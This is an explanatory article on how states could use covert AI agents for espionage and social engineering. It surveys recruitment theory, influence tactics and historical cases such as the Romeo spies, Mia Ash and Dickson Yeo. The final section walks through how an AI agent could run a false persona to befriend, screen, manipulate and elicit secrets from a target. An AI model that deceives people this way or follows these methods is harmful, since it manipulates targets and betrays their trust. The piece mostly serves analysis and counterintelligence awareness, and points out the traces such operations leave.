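# Covert AI agents in state espionage and social engineering

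## How spies recruit sources, and what an AI agent is

In espionage, a covert AI agent is an AI system that a government uses to get information from people who do not know they are dealing with a machine, or do not know who it works for. Governments have long collected human intelligence (HUMINT), which comes from people rather than from intercepted signals or images. They have also long practised social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving information, access or help. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold long, fluent conversations, and developers can connect them to memory and other software so that they can also take actions. A hostile intelligence service could hand part of a spy's work to such a system.

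A case officer is an intelligence officer who finds, recruits and directs sources. A source is anyone who gives information to an intelligence service, knowingly or not, and a target is a person the service wants to learn from or recruit. Officers usually call a recruited source an "agent", which can be confusing because engineers now use the same word for software.

### The recruitment cycle

Case officers work through a sequence known as the recruitment cycle. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides it into six steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and finally either passing the source to another officer or ending the relationship. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), by a RAND Corporation researcher and former CIA case officer, still describes a case officer's job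 using the first five steps.

Ruth, a fictional example, is an engineer at a company that makes pumps for submarines. A foreign government wants to know how much noise the newest pumps make. In spotting, analysts or policymakers state what information they need, and a case officer looks for people who could supply it. The officer could find Ruth through a conference programme that lists her name next to her employer's.

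The officer then assesses whether her job puts her near the information and whether she can get at it. If she designs brackets and never sees an acoustic test, the officer moves on. In this example she does run the tests, so the officer wants to know what she cares about, what worries her and whether she could keep a secret. The officer learns that her employer has twice promoted someone else over her, and that her son starts university next year.

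Development is usually the slow part. The officer, posing as a consultant, gets to know Ruth and does her a small favour. Burkett describes the officer moving from associate to friend, and later to sounding board and confidant. The officer keeps assessing Ruth during this stage, making minor requests to see how she responds. The classic first request is for something dull but not public, such as the company's internal telephone directory.

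Recruitment itself happens when the officer proposes a secret arrangement and Ruth agrees. She may instead refuse or go straight to her security department. Because of these risks, instructors at the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, told officers to hint at the proposal and leave themselves a way out in case the person refused.

If Ruth agrees, the officer begins handling her, which means training her to meet safely, telling her what to find out and questioning her about what she brings. Burkett says signs of the officer's influence at this stage include whether Ruth says where she got her information, admits when she does not know something and follows instructions on how to travel to a meeting. When the officer moves to another post, a successor has to take over that influence as well as the file.

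Some sources skip most of this process. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* notes that a "walk-in" may volunteer on the first day, while other recruitments take a long courtship whose bonds carry over into the secret work. In the same article, Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls a religious source in a country that did not allow religion. The two men prayed together, which helped sustain their relationship. Development may be the stage a machine could most easily take over, because it consists largely of conversation.

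### Why people cooperate

A source who spies can lose her job, her family and in some countries her life, so intelligence officers need to understand why anyone agrees to do it. The standard explanation is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. Mulligan still calls these the classic pillars.

Money is a common motive. Burkett cites a study of Americans caught spying, in which 47 percent of those active in the first 32 years it covered said they did it for the money. The share rose to 74 percent among those exposed between 1980 and 1989. CIA recruiters most respect sources who spy for ideological reasons, and counterintelligence officers, whose job is to find and thwart foreign spies, fear them most. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years, and Cuba paid her no salary. CIA training discourages coercion because a blackmailed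 source tends to be resentful and to do just enough to escape punishment. Ego covers both flattery and revenge, though some writers give grievance its own letter in the acronym. Ruth's lost promotions would come under ego, and her son's fees under money.

Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful. It may explain how a person starts spying, but it explains much less about how someone carries on for decades, and officers trained on it learn to look for weaknesses and exploit them. An officer who believes a source cares only about money will threaten to stop paying. A committed source then feels like hired help, and the reporting suffers.

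Burkett's replacement, RASCLS, comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose 1984 book *Influence* examined how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to say yes. The letters stand for reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

Reciprocation is the feeling that one ought to repay someone. An officer can create it by helping with a visa, giving advice on a small problem, or appearing to back down from a request. Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who offered him circus tickets at five dollars and, when he declined, chocolate bars at one dollar. Cialdini bought two, though he says he does not like chocolate. An officer can likewise make a request seem small by first mentioning a larger one.

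Commitment and consistency refer to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Burkett gives the example of Chinese interrogators in the Korean War, who got American prisoners to concede that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write the point down, expand it and defend it. Some prisoners eventually confessed on film to war crimes. The same principle applies to Ruth's telephone directory, because a person who has handed over one harmless document finds it harder to explain, even to herself, why she should refuse to hand over the next.

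An officer builds liking through shared interests, similar backgrounds and praise. Burkett says the aim is for the target to believe that the officer is one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who truly understands her. The officer gains authority from a prestigious cover job and from seeming to know the dangers better than the source does, and uses scarcity by presenting the offer as temporary. Social proof, the habit of judging what is right by what others do, is hardest to arrange because the work is secret, but an officer can mention unnamed partners who did the same task safely.

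MICE describes what Ruth wants, while RASCLS describes what the officer does to influence her. The evidence for both is fairly weak. The figures on money come from what exposed spies said about themselves. The experiments behind RASCLS tested modest requests to ordinary people, and Burkett applies the results to espionage by reinterpreting old cases. One is that of Pyotr Popov, a Soviet officer who needed the CIA's money but whose case officer also reminded him of his older brother. Such readings are plausible, but they were made after the fact. Still, almost everything RASCLS describes happens in conversation, and an officer could do much of it in writing.

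### Elicitation

Ruth can be useful without agreeing to anything. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* defines elicitation as collecting information that is not readily available "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (2015), a fuller copy of the same guidance, describes the method as deniable and easy to disguise, and says it works in person, by telephone or in writing.

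Suppose a stranger working for a foreign intelligence service sympathises with Ruth about long working hours at the conference dinner. Ruth complains that the test rig has been broken since March. She has told the service that the programme is running late, but she thinks she has only had a pleasant chat about work. She never had to decide whether to cooperate, as she would have if the service had tried to recruit her.

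Elicitation is harder for counterintelligence to detect than recruitment. A recruited source has a secret and may give it away through unexplained money or odd travel, but someone who has merely talked too much has nothing to hide or report. The officer also risks less, because there is no pitch for Ruth to report to her employer. Elicitation helps with recruitment too, since a few friendly conversations reveal what she has access to and what she resents. A machine that could elicit information but not recruit anyone would still be useful to an intelligence service.

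### What makes a language model an agent

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to produce more text in response to a user's input. By itself, it produces one response and stops. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding a goal to pursue over many steps, a memory of what has happened so far, tools such as a web browser or an email account, and software that runs the model in a loop. At each step, the software gives the model the current state of the task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, and adds the result to the memory. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the set-up for METR's own tests as a model plus a "scaffold" that supplies tools and manages the loop.

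METR measures how well an agent can work without help by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability, often 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert would need. An agent with a one-week horizon can therefore complete, at that success rate, tasks that would take an expert a week. The agent itself usually runs for less time, since agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

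METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its system could carry out well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

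Agents are less consistent in everyday work without human help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The gap is wider when agents must succeed reliably. Extrapolating from benchmark scores suggests that agents can complete tasks that take humans 26.7 hours, with 80 percent success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this figure with OpenAI's internal data and finds it 133 times too long, which puts the actual length at about twelve minutes.

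These figures do not measure how well an agent can build a friendship. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and the November results were weaker where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Deciding when Ruth is ready for a personal question seems closer to that kind of judgment than to debugging. However, a correspondence does not require a week of unbroken effort. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and exchanging messages is partly like that, because each reply is a small job, although it has to fit everything that came before.

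### Two forms of the threat

Ruth believes she is corresponding with a fellow engineer abroad, but an AI agent writes the messages under a persona, an invented identity with a history, a manner and online traces. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), contains a similar fictional scenario set in 2028. In it, an American system approaches a foreign researcher on a technical message board under an anonymous persona, and a human officer takes over after about a week. SCSP is a Washington policy organisation that wants American intelligence to adopt such tools.

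A hidden-purpose assistant hides whom it works for. Ruth knows it is software, but not that somebody has set it up to steer the conversation or pass on what she types. She uses it to tidy up test reports or to think aloud after a bad day. It needs no invented life story, and it may not need to win her over, since people already bring their work to assistants. It is best suited to elicitation, whereas a persona could in principle take Ruth through the whole recruitment cycle.

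The remedies differ too. Telling Ruth that her friend abroad is a machine ends the deception, but the same disclosure about her assistant doesn't help, because the fact hidden from her is whose interests it serves.

Both forms are distinct from AI that only breaks into computers. An agent that finds a flaw in the pump company's network and copies the files has no relationship with anyone. SCSP makes the same distinction, limiting its study to human sources and excluding cyberoperations. In practice, the two overlap. A false message that tricks an employee into giving up a password deceives a person, but usually in a single exchange and only to get into the computer. Spies also sometimes spend months befriending an insider to get into a network that has no internet connection.

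### The kinds of evidence

Successful operations stay secret, so all public evidence on this subject is incomplete. Court cases and histories describe spies who failed or were eventually exposed, including the Americans in Burkett's figures. Former officers know the work, but what they publish about AI is largely argument about the future. Mulligan says his article makes few claims about current operations, and SCSP drew only on unclassified material and expert workshops. Experiments can measure whether people trust or confide in a machine, but researchers cannot ethically have volunteers betray real secrets to a real enemy. AI companies publish threat reports on real misuse or attacks they have detected, but a company sees mainly what passes through its own services. An operator can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it where the developer cannot see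 it. Detection tests show only how often people or software catch the personas that researchers thought to build. Claims about what covert agents can do are therefore strongest where several of these sources agree, and a lack of known cases is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

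## Slow deception run by people: cases from the record

Human officers have already tried most of what a covert AI agent might do to someone like Ruth, and enough officers were caught to leave a record. The cases vary widely in pace. One invented woman collected hundreds of contacts in under a month, while one East German source spent almost 17 years inside West German intelligence before anyone exposed her.

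### Lovers, illegals and false flags

During the Cold War, East Germany's foreign intelligence service, the HVA, sent men into West Germany to start relationships with women who worked in government offices. Markus Wolf, the HVA's long-serving chief, was interested in secretaries, telephonists and filing clerks. According to the NZ Herald, these women were often young, single or unhappily married, underpaid and overqualified, and they could supply documents as well as office gossip. Wolf often chose his "Romeos" more for their affability and emotional intelligence than their looks, because he thought the women wanted intimacy most.

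The first Romeo, codenamed "Felix", was an engineering student who didn't want to give up his degree. According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, he started work in the 1950s by moving to West Germany and hanging around a bus stop, hoping to meet secretaries from the chancellery. He met one, whom the East Germans called "Norma", and began a relationship with her.

Some of these courtships ended in marriage. A man posing as a photographer courted Leonore Sütterlin, who worked at the foreign ministry in Bonn, for months before she married him. She then joined the payroll of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, according to a BBC report carried by the Macau Daily Times. A KGB defector exposed the couple in 1967, and she killed herself afterwards.

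Gabriele Gast began a relationship with an East German officer in 1968, when she was a doctoral student with no secrets to pass on. She joined the West German intelligence service as an analyst in 1973. By then, East Germany's HVA had spent five years on someone who might never have become useful. The West German background check missed the relationship, and she worked there until a defector named her in 1990.

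West German counterintelligence also spotted the Romeos by their haircuts. The Romeos wore their hair short when young West German men were growing theirs long, so officers followed men with short hair and arrested them when they first made a mistake. The CIA says the East Germans took years to work out what was giving their men away. A wider search in the 1970s caught 81 important East German spies, according to Time's *Mischa Meets His Match*.

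Other officers, known as "illegals", lived abroad as invented people and had to keep up the false identity with everyone they met. They had no embassy post and no diplomatic immunity. At the end of 1964 the HVA sent Erika Reißmann to West Germany as "Ursula Richter". From 1966 she held a series of jobs around Bonn that gave her access to information East Berlin wanted. She stayed until August 1985, when she went home because she feared arrest.

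The Soviet Union also used illegals, and Russia continued the practice after 1991. In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people in the United States, some of whom had lived there for more than a decade. One couple, "Donald Heathfield" and "Tracey Foley", had taken the identities of two Canadians who died as infants. Prosecutors charged all ten with working for a foreign government without registering, and some with money laundering, but none with espionage. The FBI had watched the group for about ten years, which may be why the group achieved so little. Russia got its people back in a prisoner swap within two weeks of the arrests.

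An illegal is expensive because employers, neighbours and border officials can all examine the false identity, whereas an online persona has to satisfy only the people who bother to check it.

In a false-flag recruitment, an officer pretends to work for a different country or organisation. A target who would never help Russia might help an allied country or a private client. Counterintelligence services use the same trick in stings, and one FBI case shows how much of the deception can be done in writing. In April 2020 Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer with the US Navy, sent a foreign government a package offering to sell secrets about submarine reactors. That government passed it to the FBI, and from December an FBI employee wrote to Toebbe by encrypted email, posing as the country's representative.

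Toebbe was wary of meeting anyone and wanted proof that his correspondent was genuine. To reassure him, the FBI arranged a signal at a site in Washington associated with the country, over a holiday weekend in May 2021. He then accepted payment in cryptocurrency and left a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at an agreed spot in West Virginia. The FBI arrested him that October. It had taken the FBI six months of email to get him to the first delivery without a meeting, but he had volunteered, so nobody had to find or recruit him. Email alone was also not quite enough, because someone had to arrange a physical signal in Washington.

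### Profiles that collect connections

The security consultant Thomas Ryan invented Robin Sage, a 25-year-old "cyber threat analyst" at a US Navy command, to test how the people who guard American secrets behaved online. He gave her profiles on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the profiles gained nearly 300 connections in less than a month among security specialists, military personnel and staff at intelligence agencies and defence contractors. One of these connections worked for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

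Sage obtained a good deal without asking for secrets. A soldier posted a photograph of himself on patrol in Afghanistan, and data embedded in the file gave his exact location. The satellite contractor's badly set up profile revealed the answers to the security questions on his personal email account. Others exposed their home addresses and family photos. People invited Sage to dinner, to apply for jobs, to speak at a conference in Miami and to review a technical paper by a NASA researcher.

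Ryan thought that "everything in her profile screamed fake". Her ten years of experience would have begun when she was 15, her job did not exist, and she had the same name as an annual special-forces exercise. Some people noticed, and Ryan says they had more or less caught him by the second day. They rang the number she gave, asked her to write from a military email address, or looked for her among the graduates of the university she claimed. However, they had no central place to warn others, and the doubts they posted online didn't stop new people from connecting with her. Ryan got no connections at the FBI or the CIA.

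The exercise shows how easily a stranger could enter a professional network in 2010. It doesn't give a success rate, because the newspaper doesn't report how many people turned her down. It was also too short to test whether anyone would have confided in her over time.

Nine years later, someone tried a quieter version on Washington's foreign-policy circles. "Katie Jones" claimed on LinkedIn to be a Russia specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a well-known think tank. She had only 52 connections, but they included a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senior aide to a senator and Paul Winfree, an economist under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve board. For *Experts*, an Associated Press investigation, Satter (2019) spoke to about 40 people who had connected with her. Many said they routinely accept invitations from strangers, including Winfree,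 who said, "I literally accept every friend request that I get."

Jones's face appeared to come from a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs that compete until one can produce realistic pictures. Hao Li, a graphics researcher, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on one cheek. A generated face has an advantage over a stolen one because there is no original to find. But her biography gave her away. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at the London think tank Chatham House, had recently been caught up in a separate espionage operation and was on his guard. If she had really spent years in that job, he said, "I ought to have heard of her." Neither the think tank nor the university she named had any record of her.

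The account vanished shortly after the AP asked LinkedIn about it. Jonas Parello-Plesner, once the target of an espionage operation that began on LinkedIn, thought a state was probably behind Jones, but nobody has established which one. Satter's article contains no example of Jones asking anyone for information, so the account may have disappeared while its operator was still choosing whom to talk to. Parello-Plesner noted that Jones's connections were already useful because other users could read them as a kind of endorsement.

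### Friendships that ended in malware

Operators used two personas linked to Iran to build relationships. With each persona, they aimed to get a person to open a file that would give the operators access to an employer's computers.

"Mia Ash" was a fake online persona, presented as a young photographer in London. Hackers had created her by April 2016, according to *The Curious Case of Mia Ash*, the original investigation by the American security company Secureworks. Around the end of that year, the same hackers sent malicious emails to organisations in the Middle East, apparently without success. On 13 January 2017, they used the persona to contact an employee of one of those organisations on LinkedIn, claiming that she was trying to reach out to people around the world.

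They exchanged messages about their work, photography and travels. Within about a week she had encouraged him to move to Facebook, and they also wrote by email and WhatsApp. On 12 February, after thirty days of contact, she sent him a "photography survey" and urged him to open it at work, through his company email account, so that it would function properly. The survey was a spreadsheet that could install a program giving the hackers full control of his computer.

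Secureworks traced Mia's pictures to a Romanian photographer's accounts, her job description to an American photographer's LinkedIn page and her blog posts to quotations from various sources. Some of her connections were photographers, who made her look authentic. The rest were mostly mid-level technical staff and project managers at oil, technology, aerospace, healthcare and consulting organisations, in countries including Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United States. People in these jobs often have wide access to their employers' networks.

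Secureworks attributed the Mia persona to a group it associates with the Iranian government, because the tools and targets matched the group's earlier work. It calls this an assessment based on circumstantial evidence. Dark Reading's *Iranian Hackers Ensnared Targets via Phony Female Photographer* reports that Secureworks researchers saw attempts to get network passwords but could not tell what information the hackers were after. The researchers also found a man who had probably known Mia since before June 2016 and was probably still in touch with her when they published. Someone had registered web domains using a mixture of his details and hers. The researchers considered whether this was a romantic gesture, whether the hackers had taken over his accounts, and whether he worked for them.

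The "Marcella Flores" deception took much longer. Her profile placed her in Liverpool, and her target was a supply chain manager at a small subsidiary of an American aerospace and defence contractor. Proofpoint, the security company that protected the target's email, dates their first contact on social media to late 2019 in its report *I Knew You Were Trouble*. From at least November 2020 she sent him friendly emails, photographs and a flirtatious video, none of which contained anything harmful. In early June 2021 she sent a diet survey that drew on subjects they had already discussed. Proofpoint blocked the survey, which concealed a program for collecting information from his computer and sending it back, including lines from files that might hold passwords.

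Proofpoint calls this a campaign lasting years. The evidence for regular conversation covers about eight months, though the two had been connected online for longer. Those months of chat still gave the operators a believable reason for this man to open this file, which a stranger would not have had.

Facebook removed Marcella's account in July 2021 along with a network of similar ones. Facebook's own report, *Taking Action Against Hackers in Iran* (Dvilyanski and Agranovich, 2021), describes personas with profiles on several platforms, often posing as recruiters or employees of defence companies. Others claimed to work in medicine, journalism, hospitality or for airlines. The operators sometimes kept in contact with a target for months, and they usually moved the conversation off Facebook before sending anything malicious. Facebook traced some of their software to an IT company in Tehran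 with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Dvilyanski told reporters it was hard to know how successful the campaign had been (AFP, *Facebook says Iran-based spies targeted defense workers*, 2021).

### Dickson Yeo's consultancy reports

Jun Wei Yeo, also known as Dickson Yeo, wanted information from people and did not need access to their computers. The best account of his work is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, a set of facts that he and prosecutors agreed to in July 2020.

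Yeo was a Singaporean doctoral student when he gave a presentation in Beijing in 2015. Afterwards, people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to realize that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused but kept working for them, and later used the same recruitment method on Americans.

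In 2018 an operative told Yeo to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave the company the name of a prominent American firm and, by his own account, received more than 400 résumés, 90 percent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to an operative. He also searched a professional networking site for people with useful jobs, and the site's recommendation system kept suggesting more. Yeo checked the new suggestions almost every day and later told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

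His Chinese contacts advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children, and whether the two of them got on well. Ruth, with her missed promotions and her son's university fees, would have scored highly. The statement describes three Americans who wrote for him:

| Source | What he confided to Yeo | What he wrote about | Payment in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
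| Civilian working on the Air Force's F-35B aircraft programme | Money troubles | A report, plus information on what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean politically | None given |
| Army officer at the Pentagon | Trauma from serving in Afghanistan | How an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China | $2,000 or more, sent to his wife's bank account |
| State Department employee | Dissatisfaction at work, money troubles and worry about retirement | A serving member of the US cabinet | $1,000 or $2,000 |

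Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia, which makes this a mild kind of false flag. He hid who the customer was, but not that he wanted information and would pay for it. At least one source, a State Department employee, knew he was taking a risk, because he feared losing his pension if the department found out.

The operatives told Yeo to get classified material from the army officer and offered Yeo more money if the officer became a permanent source. In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States, planning to ask the officer for the material and to reveal that he worked for China. Officials stopped him at the airport, questioned him and eventually arrested him. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, which does not explain how investigators had found him.

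Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer, received a 20-year prison sentence in 2019 for passing details of secret operations to China. Satter notes that this case also began when a Chinese spy posing as a recruiter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn.

### The Five Eyes bulletin

By 2026, security agencies were describing job advertisements like Yeo's as a standard method. On 3 June, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint bulletin about Chinese military intelligence. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* calls it the first joint bulletin of its kind and refers to thousands of adverts. Recruiters used to contact people directly on LinkedIn, but they increasingly post jobs and wait for targets to apply.

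The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* describes how intelligence officers or their associates pose as recruiters or consultants for a company outside China. They advertise for foreign-policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They hold any interviews by video or phone and hide who they are. They may ask about an applicant's government contacts, or ask a sailor about his ship.

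The candidate then writes a trial report on a topic such as international trade or China's relations with another country. The recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for the next one. At some point the conversation moves to a "more secure" channel, typically an encrypted messaging app. Each report pays from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and the recruiter offers more for more sensitive material. The money comes through services such as PayPal or Western Union, or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the candidate has never dealt with.

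The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) warns that job candidates often realise something is wrong only after they have shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Applying for a job also puts them more at ease than a stranger's message would, because they made the first move and expect an employer to ask about their experience.

Much of what the recruiters want is unclassified. The agencies say it can be combined with more sensitive reporting to form a fuller picture, so a journalist or academic with no clearance may still be worth paying. Reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received such approaches after they published an investigation into China's repression of its critics abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes a "William Harrison"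 of Singapore who offered $300 an article plus bonuses. When he moved to WhatsApp, his details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name. A "Gregory Thompson" of New York sent a link resembling ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had used before. Evidently, a single approach can be used both to buy information and to break into a computer.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated and constitutes malicious slander". The spokesperson called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network, accused its members of unscrupulous spying around the world, and told Britain to stop what the statement called a clumsy, self-staged show. The bulletin gives few details that could be used to check this denial. It mentions prosecutions, job losses and withdrawn clearances but names no one. Yeo's signed statement is better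 evidence because it describes the fake company, the résumés and the paid reports in detail, but the events it covers ended in 2019.

Official estimates of how many people have been approached this way are large and imprecise. Germany's domestic intelligence service said in December 2017 that Chinese spies had contacted more than 10,000 Germans through LinkedIn. By 2019, Satter reported, British, French and German officials had all warned of foreign spies contacting thousands of people on the site. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, said Chinese spies had approached about 20,000 people online in the UK. These figures count attempts, which may be no more than connection requests, and don't show how many people replied or gave anything away. In 2019 William Evanina, then head of American counterintelligence, illustrated the method's efficiency with the example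 of someone in Shanghai sending friend requests to 30,000 targets, but he did not present that number as a count.

### What needs only text, and what needs a person

Sorting the cases by whether a technique relied on written messages or required someone to be physically present gives a rough idea of which techniques an AI agent could take over, since an agent can easily do only the writing.

| Technique | What text and patience can do | What needs a body, a meeting or money |
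|---|---|---|
| Romance | Flirting, regular contact, listening to troubles | Dates, marriage and a shared home |
| Living as an illegal | Very little | Identity papers, a job, years of daily life |
| False flag | The claim to represent someone else, and most of the correspondence | Proof for a wary target, collection of material, payment |
| Collecting connections | All of it, with a picture | Nothing |
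| Befriending someone to plant malware | The whole relationship, with photographs and perhaps a video | Nothing physical, though the malware has to work |
| Paid reports | Adverts, ranking résumés, setting and discussing assignments | Payment, and sometimes an interview or a meeting |

Paying sources is easier than it was in the Romeos' time. Yeo's handlers gave him a bank card to pay his American contacts, while the recruiters in the bulletin pay online. But someone still has to own the accounts, and payments leave records, so a persona that pays its sources is easier to trace than one that only chats.

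Meeting in person matters most when the request becomes serious. Yeo built his rapport with the army officer partly in person, and he travelled overseas to ask for classified material. Mallory travelled to Shanghai to meet the people who had found him online. Jonna Mendez, a former chief of disguise at the CIA, told Asia Times of human intelligence, "You can't do it from an armchair." The Toebbe case is a partial exception, but he wanted to sell before anyone wrote to him. None of these cases shows a stranger using text alone to turn a reluctant person into a knowing source of classified secrets. But people working online have spent years trying to get targets to supply unclassified reports or open dangerous attachments.

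Exposed cases also over-represent failures, and even Gast's employer found out about her only because somebody else defected. The way investigators find online personas skews the sample further. Secureworks and Proofpoint, which were guarding computer networks, discovered Mia and Marcella because both eventually sent a malicious file. If Marcella had spent those eight months only asking her friend about delivery dates and suppliers, Proofpoint's software would have had no malicious file to block.

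## How an AI agent could keep up a friendship and collect from it

Apart from the malicious file, Marcella's operators had to pick the supply chain manager, keep her life story consistent, remember what he had told her and know when to write again. An AI agent that took over such a friendship would need a way to do each of these jobs. Each job can go wrong and leaves records that an investigator might find.

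### The task and the target

A human would almost certainly set the collection task, because only the intelligence service knows what information it is missing. In Ruth's case, the service wants to know how much noise the newest pumps make. Few people would ask a friend that, so someone has to break the question down into things engineers mention in conversation, such as test dates, delays and troublesome parts.

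In real cases, the tasks given to recruits can be fairly open-ended. In June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites for fake consulting firms, which prosecutors say Chinese intelligence had used in a campaign that began in November 2023. Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026) reports that the operators wanted research reports or inside information. FDD's *FBI Web Domain Seizures Highlight China’s Virtual Espionage Strategy* (2026) describes recruits writing national security assessments.

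An agent with a loosely defined task could spend months on pleasant chat and have little to report, but if the task is narrow, its questions keep coming back to acoustics and Ruth may notice. The questions also leave evidence of what the service doesn't know. If five engineers let an investigator read their chats, and each one's online friend had asked about the same test rig, the investigator could make a good guess at the task.

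An agent could look for targets in public posts, conference programmes and professional profiles. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Privacy* that profiling people from scattered posts used to take too much expert work to do on a large scale, and that language models remove most of that work. They describe AutoProfiler, a system in which four specialised agents gather and analyse a person's raw posts. Its developers identified some anonymous Reddit users by comparing the results with public profiles elsewhere. Most other studies used tidy data chosen because it contained personal details, so they probably overstate how well such profiling works on ordinary posts.

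A profile could place Ruth at the pump company and suggest that she is unhappy there, but it is much less likely to show whether she sees the acoustic results. The agent would have to find that out in conversation and drop her if she doesn't. Criminals already screen people this way. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting scams, in which a gang befriends someone for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. One trafficking victim said workers had to learn a person's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept raising doubts.

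A spy would screen people for access instead of money. Screening means abandoning many conversations, and some of the people dropped may remember that someone asked them odd questions and then lost interest.

### The persona, its memory and its timing

The persona gives Ruth a reason to talk to a stranger and explains the stranger's curiosity about pumps. Scammers can avoid awkward questions by giving a persona a job that the victim knows nothing about. A spy often can't, because someone like Ruth will discuss her work only with a person who understands it. That exposes the persona to people like Keir Giles, who knew his field well enough to doubt that Katie Jones belonged to it. A language model can discuss pumps at length, but it can't supply former colleagues who remember the persona. Investigators can also check whatever the persona claims in public, such as an employer or a degree.

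Remembering past conversations is partly a storage problem. Many current models can process a thousand short messages at once, which is about the length of a novella. Software often supplies the model with summaries instead, as Gressel's research agent did for each past day's chat.

Summaries can introduce lasting errors. Suppose Ruth writes that her son has ruled out Leeds, and the summary records that he has chosen it. The agent may then congratulate her in June and ask about his move there in September. A human officer could make the same mistake, but would probably remember Ruth's correction. The agent will keep repeating it until the software corrects the file. Ruth can also scroll back through the whole conversation on her phone. If investigators obtained the agent's memory file, they would have a dated history of the operation.

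The software also has to decide when to write. An agent's great advantage is that waiting costs little. An intelligence service could keep up friendships with hundreds of students as unproven as Gabriele Gast once was, and drop those who go into careers of no use to it, such as banking. It would still have to pay for computing. Gressel's insiders said that trafficked workers were cheaper than commercial models, but a state would be comparing the cost of the models with the cost of trained, multilingual officers.

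Bad timing can still ruin the friendship. The agent may ask a personal question too soon, or be so attentive that Ruth finds it strange. The platform also logs the time of every message and can compare the timing across accounts.

### Notes, reports and the handover

When Ruth writes that she can't talk on Thursday because the rig is running again, the agent can turn the remark into a dated note that the test rig works. The agent has her exact words, whereas an officer at a dinner has to remember what he heard until he can write it down. But the agent may take a joke literally, or drop the "I think" from something Ruth wasn't sure about. Ruth may also be wrong, or she may have reported the contact to her security department, which is now choosing what she says. The notes link real names to what each person disclosed, so losing them would be dangerous for the service.

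Someone then has to turn the notes into a report, and the evidence that AI does this reliably is thin. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, reviewed 74 studies, mostly about analysing public information. More than twenty included concerns about hallucination, in which a model produces false statements that look like facts. Only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinated, and the rate was 4 percent under favourable conditions that others cannot reproduce. Palmieri and colleagues also cite a test based on the real work of cyber-threat analysts, in which no model wrote reports good enough for the analysts to accept. They recommend that people stay responsible for checking and reporting.

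Reports from a covert friendship are even harder to check. An analyst can look up a public document again, but if Ruth is the only source for the rig, the agent has to raise the subject with her again without making her suspicious. An invented detail could therefore reach senior officials before anyone caught it. The agent's server also has to send its reports to the service, and that connection may link a harmless-looking friend to a government.

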